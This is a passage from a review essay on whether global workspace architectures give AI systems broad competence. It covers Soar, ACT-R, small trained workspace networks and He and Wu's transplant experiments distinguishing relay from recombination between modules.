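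Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes independent modules for perception, movement and long-term memory that share information almost entirely through working memory. Another module, procedural memory, contains knowledge about how to act. In each cycle, it selects a single internal action that fits the current contents of working memory. That action can start a memory search or a movement, or change what perception does, and the results influence the next selection. This cycle is an unusually clear example of state-dependent attention.

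The case that these architectures have a bottleneck is weaker. Soar puts no limit on how many items its working memory can hold, so contents don't have to compete for a place. As in Hearsay-II, the competition is over what to do next. ACT-R has a fixed set of buffers that each hold one small bundle of related facts, but its modules have their own buffers, so a retrieved memory doesn't have to displace the object the agent is looking at.

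Neither Soar nor ACT-R broadcasts in Baars's sense, because only procedural memory can read all of working memory. Subasioglu and Subasioglu themselves point out that the modules for perception, movement and long-term memory access only their own buffers. If an ACT-R agent sees the word "lemon", its long-term memory doesn't receive the word until a rule requests a search for it.

Relaxing the conditions enough for both architectures to pass would let many other systems pass too. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) finds that working memory is often simply a cache for the current model of the world, the system's state or its goals, and lists 22 architectures that use it this way.

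Soar and ACT-R have nevertheless supported a much wider range of programs than the systems built explicitly on workspace theory. In both architectures, sequences of the basic cycle can produce planning and language processing without separate modules for them. When a Soar agent's knowledge doesn't determine its next step, the architecture creates a subproblem in which the agent can plan or reason about the situation. Soar then saves the result as a new rule. But any one agent has a narrower range than the framework, since it starts with whatever rules and knowledge its programmers give it.

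The comparison also provides some evidence that limited working memory can be an obstacle to breadth when people write the knowledge by hand. Laird, who helped create Soar, thinks its unlimited working memory can make complex agents easier to develop. ACT-R's tighter limit leads programmers to keep intermediate results in long-term memory and to add special buffers for some tasks, including language. Laird's view is a judgement about design, not an experimental result. The argument that a bottleneck forces a system to find compact, reusable representations applies only to systems that learn their representations.

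### What kept them narrow

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that nobody could extend early workspace programs without significant changes to the architecture, citing CMattie, IDA and Shanahan's robot as examples. This is largely correct if the architecture includes the modules and the form in which they exchange information. But most of these designs could have taken on new tasks without much change to the workspace itself or the rules for what enters it.

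| System | What a new task could reuse | What programmers would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-II | Blackboard, monitor and scheduler | Knowledge sources and levels for the new subject |
| CMattie and IDA | Competition among codelets, and broadcast | Codelets for the new messages and decisions |
| LIDA's test agents | The cognitive cycle | Feature detectors, actions and timings |
| Shanahan's robot | The two loops and the veto | New associations, and extra brain areas for extra actions |
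| Soar | The whole architecture | Rules and other knowledge |
| ACT-R | Most of the architecture | Rules and other knowledge, and sometimes extra buffers |

Shanahan's robot could be extended to some tasks more easily than others. Teaching it about a yellow cylinder would take only a few more lines in the training script. Adding a fourth action would require another motor area and another pair of association areas, all copies of existing components. But a task such as "find the cylinder that is not next to the red one" would need representations that combine parts, and Shanahan lists their absence as a basic weakness of the design.

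The history of Hearsay also supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, although their judgement doesn't cover it. The earlier Hearsay-I had a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words. Erman and Lesser write in *The Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System* that experience with it led to a more general architecture that could handle harder problems, such as larger vocabularies. Expanding the vocabulary to 1,011 words therefore involved a redesign, even though the task was still speech understanding.

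A fixed vocabulary is one case of a wider restriction on every message that modules exchange. Shanahan (2005), in *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject*, sets two requirements for any workspace: all the specialists must potentially be able to understand the broadcasts, and they must serve a common purpose. The early designers met the first requirement by choosing a shared format in advance, such as labelled hypotheses in Hearsay-II or image-like maps in the robot. This made broadcasting easy but new modules hard to add, because each one had to read and write a format designed for other purposes. A chess module added to Hearsay-II, for example, would have found only hypotheses about sounds and words on the blackboard.

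Learning did not remove this restriction. The Stroop network learned which input to follow, and Soar and ACT-R can learn new rules and facts. But Laird points out that learning cannot modify the modules or their connections in either architecture. An agent can become better at using the senses and memories it has, but it can't develop a new kind of module when a task requires one.

The workspace itself did slow the robot, because contents have to pass through it one at a time. Shanahan's robot needed roughly eight cycles, or six seconds, to evaluate each action. Evaluating ten possible actions would have taken about a minute, and looking further ahead would have taken much longer, since three actions at each of four steps make 3⁴ = 81 sequences. A faster computer would reduce the delay, and a better search method could skip most of the sequences, but neither would have given the robot anything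 new to predict. The workspace therefore probably limited the robot's range less than the handful of associations in its training script did.

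## Small trained networks with a workspace

Neural networks can learn both their message format and their knowledge from examples instead of relying on programmers, so they are a better test of what a workspace adds. Since 2021, researchers have trained several small networks with workspaces and compared most of them with similar networks that lack all or part of the workspace.

### Learning a common code

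Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023), in *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, built a simple version of the design VanRullen and Kanai had proposed. Their network connects vision and language. A vision module encodes a picture of a coloured triangle, diamond or egg in 12 numbers, and a language module uses another 12 to encode a sentence describing the picture. Small networks translate both codes into a workspace of 12 numbers and back.

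Matched pairs of pictures and sentences can be hard to collect, but the network needs fairly few. Suppose it has to match the letters a, b and c with the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Translating each letter into a number and back checks only that the matching is one-to-one, which leaves six possibilities. Two examples, a with 1 and c with 3, are enough to identify the right one. With shapes, 5,000 matched pairs plus plenty of unmatched data worked about as well as 30,000 matched pairs alone. Much of this reduction comes from the round-trip training, which two modules can also do without a shared code. Devillers and colleagues report that the network's performance also depended on the shared workspace.

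A shared code can also let a skill learned with one sense work with another. In *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace*, Maytié, Devillers and colleagues (2024) trained an agent by trial and error to move a shape to the centre of a picture and turn it upright. During training it received only a list of the shape's properties, such as its position and angle. It then did the task nearly as well from pictures, with no further training, and an agent trained on pictures could likewise work from the list. Transfer also worked in a second task, in which a simulated robot had to reach a table in a factory.

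Maytié and colleagues credit broadcast for the transfer, because a version trained only to align the two codes, without translating back out of the workspace, did not transfer. But a version that kept the outward translation and dropped the round trips didn't transfer either, so broadcast alone was not enough. Broadcasting improved the code during training, but the agent doesn't need it while acting, because it makes decisions directly from the workspace. *Multimodal Dreaming* (2025) extends the design with a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change.

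### Competing for a few slots

Devillers and colleagues saw no need for competition because they had only two modules. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) had already made competition central. It replaced the pairwise links between a network's modules with a few shared slots. At each step, the slots send out queries based on their current contents, the modules that best match the queries write to the slots, and every module reads the result.

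Some gains were slight. A Transformer (the architecture behind most language models) scored 71.3% with a workspace and 70.8% without one when tested on finding a hidden object at the end of a video. The number of slots mattered much more when a network had to predict the paths of bouncing balls.

| Slots in the workspace | How well the network told the balls apart (1 is perfect) | Prediction error |
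|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.080 |

A workspace with two slots did worse than no workspace, and one with ten did barely better. These results are some of the best evidence that a bottleneck can help a network that learns, but only a narrow range of slot counts helped, and the researchers had to find it by trial and error.

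Goyal and colleagues also trained networks on one Atari game and then on another, using 36 pairs of games. Networks with a workspace outscored those without one by a median of 13% on the first game and 11% on the second. Goyal and colleagues attribute this partly to better transfer between games, but the lead is about the same on both games, so the workspace may simply have made the networks better at learning Atari games.

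In *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent*, Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2024) set out to meet all four conditions on the 2023 list by Butlin, Long and colleagues. Their agent searches 3D scans of real buildings for an object that makes a noise, such as a dripping sink. The noise may stop long before the agent gets there. The agent has one module for sight and one for hearing, and its working memory is the workspace. At each step, the contents of that memory help determine how much the agent takes in from each sense and also feed back into both modules. The agent learned to imitate an expert program from 500,000 recorded steps.

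It reached the object about 80% of the time at almost every memory size. A baseline without the broadcast and the attention mechanism did worse with a small memory and caught up as the memory grew. Since the baseline lacked both, the comparison can't show which of them helped. Dossa and colleagues ran each version only five times.

The size of the sensory codes may explain why the advantage disappeared. Dossa and colleagues report that each sense was encoded in 64 numbers. If every version used codes of that size, only the memories of 32 and 64 numbers were smaller than the two codes combined (128 numbers), and the agents with larger memories had no bottleneck by the 2023 list's definition. The smaller agents also shifted their attention more during a search, while the largest settled on one pattern almost immediately.

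The workspace did not retain information as the theory suggests it should. While the noise was playing, a separate network could predict from the agent's memory what kind of object the agent was looking for. The network's accuracy fell abruptly when the noise stopped, as it did with the baseline. Dossa and colleagues suggest that a harder task might reveal more benefits, or that the four conditions aren't detailed enough to capture what a workspace does for animals.

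### Adding by counting

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, trained a network to add by counting up from one number, as a child can before memorizing sums. One module reads a digit, one adds 1 to whatever the workspace holds, and one outputs the answer. A router controls a gate for each module and can change the gates at each of 20 steps. To add 3 to 4, it should open the input gate once, the adding gate three times and then the output gate, so that the workspace holds 4, 5, 6 and 7 in turn. The network gives only the last digit of a sum, so its answer to 9 + 4 should be 3.

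The router is an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a memory from one step to the next. It receives the number to add, but not the digit it is being added to.

In the first version, each digit is a row of ten positions with a single 1 in it, and Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen built the adding module by hand to shift the 1 along by one place. Only the router had to learn, and it was correct on all 90 combinations of the ten starting digits and nine numbers to add.

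The second version reads images of handwritten digits and learns much more. A vision module compresses each image into 12 numbers, and trained networks translate these into a workspace of ten numbers. The adding module also learned its operation, while the researchers supplied the correct sequence of gates. The router then learned to produce the sequences itself, and the network reached 90.0% accuracy. It often kept adding after giving its answer, but Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen expect better training settings to fix this.

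They tested the first version on longer and unfamiliar sums by leaving some of the numbers to add out of training. In one test, the network was trained on adding numbers from 1 to 7 and then had to add 9. The baselines were an LSTM without a workspace and a small Transformer, both tuned in the same way as the router. The workspace network clearly beat both in every test except the one where the networks were trained on 1 to 7 and had to add 8. It also had fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Judging by the layer sizes, the router had roughly 67,000 and the LSTM 270,000.

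The networks' internal states help explain the result. The workspace network takes longer to answer as the number to add grows, and its state while adding 4 resembles its state one step earlier while adding 3. The baselines' states hardly change over the 20 steps, which suggests they recall a stored answer. Recall works for sums seen in training but helps little with new ones.

The comparison favours the workspace network in two ways. Its adding module came ready-made, so the network only had to learn how many times to use it, while the baselines had to learn addition. Training also rewarded quick answers, which encourages memorising in any network that can answer immediately. The workspace network can't answer immediately, because it can only add 1 at a time. A router connected directly to the adding module, with no workspace in between, would be a more informative baseline, but Chateau-Laurent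 and VanRullen didn't test one.

The new chains also differed only slightly from those used in training. The numbers to add ran from 1 to 9, so no chain had more than nine additions, and every chain repeated the same operation. The network had 20 steps and needed two of them to read the digit and deliver the answer, so it could count up by at most 18. Nobody tested whether it could combine two different operations in an order it had not been trained on.

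The network couldn't multiply reliably, because the number of additions needed depends on the digit in the workspace and the router has no access to that digit. To multiply by 3, the network would need to add 1 four times if it started from 2, but six times if it started from 3. The router could still learn a fixed schedule for "multiply by 3", but the schedule would be wrong for most digits. State-dependent attention would let this network do a new kind of task. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen suggest letting the contents of the workspace influence the gates.

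### Cutting a workspace that the agent relies on

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) tests what happens when an agent loses part or all of its workspace. The agent moves around a small grid world for up to 32 steps. It receives two brief cues, a colour and a type of object, and has to remember both while it moves. It reports the colour at one signal and the type of object at a later one. Its workspace has four slots, to match common estimates of how many items people can hold in visual memory, and each slot holds 16 numbers.

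Phua trained 20 copies of the agent, each from a different random starting point, to imitate a program that always chose the correct action. Each copy then played 32 new episodes at each capacity.

| Slots available | Episodes with both reports correct |
|---|---|
| 4 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 28.1% |
| 0 | 0% |

The drop from four slots to two is very large. Phua reports two standardised effect sizes for it, 9.70 in the results section and 1.65 in the discussion, but only 9.70 fits the reported averages.

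The meaning of the drop is less clear, because Phua removed the slots after training. The agent had learned to read four slots together and then received only two. An agent trained with two slots from the start might remember two cues well. The experiment measures how badly the damage affects this agent, not how much capacity the task requires.

In a smaller test with five copies, a separate decoder could recover what the agent had seen about as well with one slot as with four. So a workspace can hold information that the rest of the system does not use. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* also reports a trained model that barely uses its broadcast.

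Phua also compared the agent with two others that had no workspace. The intact workspace agent chose the correct action on 90.7% of steps, compared with 16.1% for a feedforward agent, which has no memory, and 15.2% for a recurrent agent with a 64-unit memory. Guessing among the seven possible actions would be correct on 14.3% of steps.

Cues could reach an agent only through the workspace, which makes these figures less decisive than they look. The other two agents never received the cues, so even a perfect memory wouldn't have helped them. An agent with its workspace switched off was bound to fail for the same reason. The experiment confirms that the workspace carried the information, but doesn't show that a workspace is better than an ordinary recurrent memory, which could probably hold two cues if it received them.

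### Noise inside the workspace and noise at the door

A shared store can spread errors as well as useful information. Phua added random noise to the slots just after the agent wrote to them. Noise at about 4% of the typical signal size cut the accuracy of the agent's reports from 100% to 75%, and noise at 10% cut it to near chance. Two standard remedies, including training the agent with noise in its workspace, made no real difference.

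Phua concludes that broadcasting amplifies noise. This is possible in principle, since one corrupted slot affects everything that reads it. But in this agent only the part that chooses actions reads the slots, so the experiment shows only that noise reaches one reader. A control agent with no workspace was also fragile. Its accuracy fell to 75% when noise in its recurrent memory reached about 6%, although it started from only about 80%. Broadcasting may therefore not be the main cause of the fragility.

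Another version of the agent coped much better. It has a self-model, an extra module that monitors the workspace and learns to predict whether the agent's next report will be correct. In the main experiment, this version stayed above 80% accuracy even with noise half the size of the signal. It remained robust when Phua switched the self-model off, so the protection must come at least partly from how the agent was trained. The agent was less reliable in a test with five copies, two of which fell to 75% accuracy with noise at about 17% of the signal's size.

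A workspace can also filter out noise by selecting what enters it. Phua's agent can't do this, because it fills its four slots in a fixed order and overwrites the first when all are full. In *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026) added a learned selector to the kind of workspace Devillers and colleagues designed. They gave the network a picture, a sentence and a list of properties, all representing the same shape, and corrupted two of the three. The selector gives each input a weight, and the workspace holds the weighted mixture.

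The researchers trained the workspace and the classifiers that read it on clean data only, then froze them and trained just the selector's 4,544 parameters on noisy data. Two rival systems, which required retraining 20 to 25 times as many parameters, performed worse at most of the noise levels that were absent from their training data.

Bertin-Johannet and colleagues trained the selector on one of five tasks, such as identifying the shape's colour, and it helped just as much with the other four. In another test, they always corrupted one type of input during training. When that input was later the only clean one, the selector usually selected it, and accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. The selector also helped when there was no added noise. When identifying a film's genre from its poster and plot summary, the network scored 65.3 out of 100 with the selector and 60.4 with random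 weights.

These results don't contradict Phua's, because the noise entered at different points. A selector can reject a bad input, but it can't remove noise that arises after selection. A system with many readers would probably need protection at both points.

### Which conditions the networks meet

Judged by the 2023 list, only one of these designs has a good claim to meet every condition.

| Network | Parallel modules | Limited store with selection | Broadcast to all modules | State-dependent attention |
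|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Devillers and colleagues | Yes, two | Limited store, no selection | Yes | No |
| Bertin-Johannet and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Dossa and colleagues | Yes, two | Yes, at least when small | Yes | Yes |
| Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen | Yes, three | Yes, through the router | To two of three | No |
| Phua | Doubtful | Limited store, no selection | To one reader | No |

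Dossa and colleagues say that the design by Goyal and colleagues fails the last condition because its workspace isn't recurrent. That seems too strict, since the slots' current contents shape the queries that determine what enters next, and in some versions those contents persist from step to step. The selector that Bertin-Johannet and colleagues added is harder to judge. It fills the workspace with an equal mixture of the inputs, then uses that mixture to choose the weights. The choice therefore depends on what the workspace holds, but only on a rough initial mixture from the same moment.

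In the addition network, the vision module sends a digit at the first step and receives nothing back while the network adds. The network would fail the 2023 list for that reason alone, though it might meet Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's condition, which requires only broadcast to enough modules.

The systems that met more of the conditions did not have wider abilities. Dossa and colleagues' agent meets the most conditions but performs only one kind of task. Devillers and colleagues' workspace fails two of the conditions, yet designs based on it produced the clearest transfer.

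### How far the skills transfer

| Network | Range of tasks | Size | Transfer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | One visual task per network, or two Atari games in turn | 2 to 10 slots in the ball test | To a second game, with further training |
| Devillers and colleagues | Matching and translating pictures and descriptions | 12 numbers in the workspace | Shared code reused to train classifiers |
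| Maytié and colleagues | One control task per agent | About 35,000 parameters per encoder with shapes | From one sense to another |
| Bertin-Johannet and colleagues | Five properties of shapes, or film genres | 4,544 parameters in the selector for shapes | To other properties and a newly clean input |
| Dossa and colleagues | Finding 21 kinds of noisy object | 32 to 512 numbers in the workspace | None to other tasks |
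| Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen | Adding 1 to 9 to a digit | 10 numbers in the workspace | To numbers left out of training |
| Phua | Remembering two cues | 64 numbers in the workspace | None to other tasks |

A workspace can be useful within a task. It lets an agent apply a skill learned with one sense to another, and lets a network repeat an operation as many times as a problem requires. A workspace of the right size can also help modules divide up the work. The lamp robot gets none of these benefits, because its modules don't learn and have almost nothing to share.

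Without retraining, the networks transferred only to cases that required no new abilities. They received a different input, answered a different question about the same shapes, or repeated an operation a different number of times. The Atari networks came closest to learning a new kind of task, but they trained on the second game for as long as on the first.

Adding modules is one way to widen a network's range. A shared code should make this easier than it was in Hearsay-II, but VanRullen and Kanai list adding modules as an open question. A new module would need learned translations to and from the existing codes, and the attention mechanism would have to learn when to select it.

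If the addition network also had a module that doubles a digit, a five-step chain of the two operations could take 2⁵ = 32 forms, all using the same ten-number workspace and no new direct connections between modules. This flexibility makes a workspace attractive to anyone who wants open-ended competence. But the router would still have to find the right chain for each new problem, and the existing router has learned only how many times to add 1.

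## Testing whether a built-in workspace is used

Comparing a network with and without its workspace can show that the workspace helps, but not what the modules do with the messages they receive. The agent that Phua trained fails without its workspace because its cues can enter only through the workspace. This failure doesn't show whether the part that chooses actions works anything out from the cues or just copies them.

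Global workspace theory makes a claim about how modules use information. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes conscious processing as broadcasting information "so that any processor can read it and act on it". The published lists of conditions require the content to be available, but none requires evidence that any module uses it.

Researchers who train AI agents to communicate encountered this problem earlier. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages reflect what it observes or intends, from positive listening, where those messages change what another agent does. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that signalling doesn't guarantee listening, because a receiver can ignore even a very informative message. Building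 separate modules doesn't guarantee that they specialise, either. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) found that modules trained together often specialise poorly, and that modular networks usually outperform undivided ones by a small margin.

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu test what trained modules do with a workspace. They look for more than positive listening, because a module can respond to a message even when the sender does all the computing.

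### Relay and recombination

Suppose one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. Jeff has the football and is in the room. When asked "Where is the football?", the network answers "room", and it could have produced this answer by recombination or by relay. In recombination, the first module broadcasts "Jeff" and the second looks up Jeff's location in its own memory. In relay, the broadcast already contains "room" and the second module only passes it on. Recombination matches the theory because each module contributes information the other lacks.

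To distinguish the two, He and Wu run the network on a second input, the donor, and copy the first module's message from that run into the original run. In the original input, Bill is in the hospital, while in the donor input he has the football and is in the kitchen.

| What the second module does with the transplanted message | Network's answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Relays the donor's answer | Kitchen |
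| Looks up Bill in its own memory | Hospital |

"Hospital" is the wrong answer for both inputs and would be right only if the two were combined, so that Bill had the football, as in the donor input, and was in the hospital, as in the original.

Transplants of this kind are common in research on neural networks, but the usual donor wouldn't settle the question. Write *a* for the first module's facts, *b* for the second module's facts, and *f*(*a*, *b*) for the correct answer. With donor facts *a*′ and *b*′, the three predictions are

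ignoring: *f*(*a*, *b*); relay: *f*(*a*′, *b*′); recombination: *f*(*a*′, *b*).

The usual donor differs only in the first module's facts, so *b*′ = *b*, and relay and recombination predict the same answer. In the example, Bill would have the football but still be in the hospital, so both would predict "hospital". The test by He and Wu therefore uses only cases where all three answers differ.

The researchers checked the method on four small networks whose computation was known from their design. Two could only relay information, and two could only recombine it. The transplant correctly identified the computation in all 4,096 cases.

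### A network with divided knowledge

The main network, AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), is a language model with 6.9 million parameters. It answers questions about invented worlds, each with four objects, four people and four places. Eight short sentences describe each world, giving either an object's holder ("The holder of football is Jeff") or a person's location ("Jeff is in the room"). Four types of question need only one of these kinds of fact, as in "Where is Jeff?" Two types, which He and Wu call composition questions, need both. One asks where an object is, and the other asks which object is in a given place.

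AFGW has four modules. One can read only the facts about who holds what, and another only the facts about who is where. The other two have no memory and only compete for the workspace. The type of question determines which module answers.

The network goes through four rounds for each word (or part of a word) it produces. In each round, the modules with memories look something up, and every module writes a packet of 640 numbers. A router assigns weights to the four packets and to an empty option, and the workspace broadcasts the weighted mixture to all the modules. That broadcast influences what they look up in the next round. For the football question, the first module can find Jeff and broadcast the name in time for the second module's last lookup.

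The part that produces words has no direct access to the workspace. It receives the question, the answer so far, and the answering module's state and last lookup, so a broadcast can affect the answer only by changing what that module does. He and Wu trained the network only on final answers, not on what to broadcast.

### What the four tests found

He and Wu trained four copies of AFGW, which correctly answered 98% of composition questions about new worlds. As a first test, they switched off the workspace by replacing every broadcast with zeros. Accuracy on the composition questions fell by 69 to 78 percentage points, while accuracy on the simpler questions fell by at most 2.3 points.

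Accuracy on composition questions fell more than the design made inevitable. The best possible guesser with access only to the answering module's facts would get 46% to 53% right. The four copies got 21% to 27%, about what picking one of four places at random would give. The workspace was always on during that stage of training, so they had probably never learned to guess well.

In the second test, the transplant, replacing one packet gave the recombined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the replacement. Only 1.0% of the outputs matched the donor's answer. As a control, He and Wu transplanted the packet from the last round, which no module reads, and none of the 2,048 outputs changed.

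He and Wu suspected that the message takes effect by changing the answering module's query, the internal signal it uses to search its memory, and they tested this with two further interventions. First, they left the transplanted message in place but restored the module's original query, so that it looked up Jeff again. The original output came back in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Then they kept the original message and installed only the query that the transplant had caused. This reproduced the transplant's output, again in 2,047 cases.

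The test needs both interventions, restoring the original query and installing the changed query alone, because the output might depend on a changed message and a changed query together. In that case, restoring the query would undo the effect, but installing the query alone wouldn't reproduce it. Here the query accounts for nearly all of the effect. When a query pointing to a third person, Cara, was installed, the network gave Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, so the installed query hadn't simply disturbed the network into giving a different answer.

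The fourth test checked whether one message could serve several modules. In a separate version of the network, one module stores who holds what, and three others store people's locations, colours and access rights. Transplanting a single packet made all three give their own recombined answers in 84% of 1,024 trials, compared with 3% without it. This is reasonably good evidence of broadcast in the theory's sense, since each receiver used the same message to find a different fact.

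### An ignored broadcast

Another of He and Wu's models also has four modules, competition for a limited workspace, and broadcast to every module. But one module can read all the facts, and the part that produces words can read the workspace. This model answers questions about short stories in which people move around and pick things up. Two copies correctly answered all 8,192 test questions, half of which required combining facts.

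Their modules hardly used the workspace. Removing the broadcast to the modules or replacing it with a donor's changed none of the 2,048 outputs, because the module with all the facts worked through each problem alone. The model did use its workspace as a buffer for words on their way to the output, so emptying it everywhere made 514 of the 2,048 answers wrong. A researcher who ran only that ablation could easily conclude, wrongly, that the modules relied on one another's messages.

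The published conditions don't exclude a design in which one module has all the information and the others have nothing to share. They require several specialised modules, but they don't require any module to have information the others need. A system can therefore meet such conditions without doing what the theory describes. A workspace theorist could reasonably object that this design isn't a fair example of specialised modules.

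Ablation can also make a workspace look less important than it is. He and Wu trained two networks that each had a second route between the modules, and switched off the workspace for half of the training examples. Switching it off after training reduced the number of correct answers, out of 512, by only 22 in the first network and 6 in the second. But the transplant changed 76 answers in the first and 134 in the second to the recombined answer, so both networks were using the workspace even though they could mostly work without it.

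### The same score, a different computation

Two further models had the same design and differed only in their training data. In both, the sending module could read both kinds of fact, so it could work out the whole answer itself. For one model, He and Wu scrambled the answering module's facts in every composition question in the training data, which made those facts useless. They left the facts intact when training the other model and when testing both.

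| Result on 512 test questions | Trained with scrambled facts | Trained with intact facts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 512 | 510 |
| Correct with the workspace off | 90 | 119 |
| Donor's answer after a standard transplant | 512 | 512 |
| Donor's answer when all three predictions differ | 512 | 0 |
| Recombined answer when all three predictions differ | 0 | 512 |

Accuracy can't show that the first model relays information while the second recombines it, because "room" is the right answer however the network reaches it. Switching off the workspace can't show this either, because the answering module then lacks information about who has the football. It needs that information whether the message would have contained the holder's name or the finished answer.

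He and Wu trained four more models with the answering module's facts scrambled in only a quarter of those training questions, and the models still relayed in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. When the facts were always intact, however, networks recombined even if one module could have computed the answer alone. How the modules divide the work therefore depends on training as well as design, so it can't be determined from architectural conditions alone.

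A more exact definition of a workspace probably wouldn't separate these two models either. Albantakis notes that the theory has no rigorous way to determine whether an arbitrary system contains a workspace. Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, proposes a measure of how strongly a group of units mediates between the other parts of a network:

*Q* = *C* × *A*.

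Here *C* is the greatest strength the group could have, given how well it receives and sends. *A* is the fraction of *C* that the group achieves, between 0 and 1. It is high when the internal states that inputs can reach are also the ones that affect the rest of the network. A group of good receivers and good senders with no connection between the two has a high *C* but a low *A*. Two other measures are the number of independent signals that get through and how widely they spread.

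In a simulated network of 64 units, these measures distinguished a planted workspace from that kind of split group, from one-way senders and receivers, and from a densely connected hub that carried little more than one signal. The workspace that the modules ignored would probably score low, provided the calculation covered only its effects on the modules. But a high score wouldn't show which module did the computing, because a relayed answer also enters the workspace from one module and affects another.

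### Whether the messages had to compete

He and Wu tested whether recombination depends on competition by training four networks without it. In these networks, the four modules and the empty option each had a fixed weight of one fifth.

These networks were as accurate as the originals. Transplanting a single packet produced the recombined answer in 1,835 of 2,048 cases, compared with 1,990 in the originals. A drop is expected, since the packet makes up only a fifth of the mixture. When He and Wu transplanted the sending module's packets from the first three rounds, both kinds of network gave the recombined answer in 2,001 cases. Learned routing concentrated the message in one packet, but the modules did not need that routing to use the message.

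Even the learned router's selections depended little on the facts. In four networks that they had trained on less data, He and Wu found that the sending module received over 95% of the router's weight on average at the decisive step, and that the weights barely changed from one world to another. The router had apparently learned which module to admit for each type of question. AFGW can support state-dependent attention, since the workspace's contents feed into the router, but this task hardly requires it.

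The shared store wasn't necessary either. In two other models, the modules read one another's packets directly. A transplant produced the recombined answer in 410 of 512 cases in one model and 399 in the other, compared with 23 and 18 without a transplant. Modules with different knowledge need some way to communicate, but it doesn't have to be a workspace.

These results may not apply to larger systems. Only two of AFGW's four modules contain facts, and the other two add no words to the mixture, so an even mixture loses little information. With hundreds of modules that all contributed information, one module's message might be lost without selection, and connecting every pair directly would take a lot of computing resources.

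### Real use and a narrow range

AFGW is a better test than the lamp robot of whether a workspace is sufficient for competence, because AFGW's modules demonstrably combine a message with their own knowledge. The robot's broadcasts change its behaviour, but each symbol only sets some flags, and no module looks up anything of its own, so one could reasonably object that the robot doesn't use broadcasts in the theory's sense.

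But AFGW can answer only six types of question, all about who holds what and who is where. Within those limits it generalises well. Without retraining, the four main copies correctly answered 973 of 1,024 composition questions about worlds with eight objects, eight people and eight places. They also answered 517 of 534 questions that linked an object, a person and a place in a combination absent from training. Both tests required the same two lookups, with more facts or different names.

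The original system has no module for facts about colours and access rights, and its workspace can't supply one, so He and Wu designed a separate version with new modules and trained it from scratch. Even the most impressive result, the redirected query, is a single operation in which the answering module uses a name to find a record. A system can therefore have a workspace and make real use of it without having open-ended competence.

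A defender could still deny that AFGW has a full workspace. Its modules and workspace reset to zero before each new token, the small unit of text a language model produces at one step, and nothing in the workspace lasts longer than four rounds. This is a problem under lists of conditions that require a workspace to maintain information. It also means that the workspace cannot sustain a train of thought from one word to the next. He and Wu also leave tests of ignition and capacity limits for future work.

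The researchers also chose which facts each module could read and which module would answer, and they blocked the direct path from the workspace to the output. These choices made the experiment unusually clear, because every route between modules was known. But AFGW therefore didn't have to identify which specialists it needed, which would be a large part of handling an unfamiliar task.

Synthetic worlds also help because a computer can mix the facts from two inputs and calculate exactly what the recombined answer should be. Without a definite prediction, the transplant can't identify the computation. Such a prediction would be much harder to make if, for example, the system were reasoning about a legal dispute and half of its internal state came from another run.

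He and Wu tried the method on a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first named an object's owner, then looked up that person's locker code in a table. Transplanting the internal representation of the name raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. He and Wu knew in advance where the message was and what would read it. To apply the method to the workspace-like representations that Anthropic found in a much larger model, researchers would first have to identify which later computations read them.

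## Capable systems without a designed workspace

Small systems can't show whether open-ended competence requires a workspace. Answering that question requires examining whether the most capable systems have a workspace that nobody designed.

### Champions at a single game

The chess computer Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997 without anything resembling a workspace. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses both to explore future positions. AlphaZero has no specialised modules that compete for a place in a shared store.

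AlphaZero shows that a system can be highly skilled without a workspace. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, which leaves open whether a system needs a workspace to handle many kinds of task. Workspace theorists could even cite AlphaZero as support, since they expect specialised processes to handle a well-practised task without a workspace.

### The 2023 verdict on Transformers and the Perceiver

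Large language models are a much better test because they can do so many kinds of tasks. In autumn 2026, people used general-purpose AI models to solve dozens of historical ciphers, according to AFP's *Mixed feelings* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems.

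In their 2023 survey, Butlin, Long and colleagues asked whether a Transformer's residual stream could be a workspace. A Transformer processes text in a fixed series of layers. At each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. This makes the stream a shared store, but it is at least as wide as the parts that use it, so it isn't an obvious bottleneck. Information also travels only from earlier layers to later ones, so no layer writes to the stream and later reads from it.

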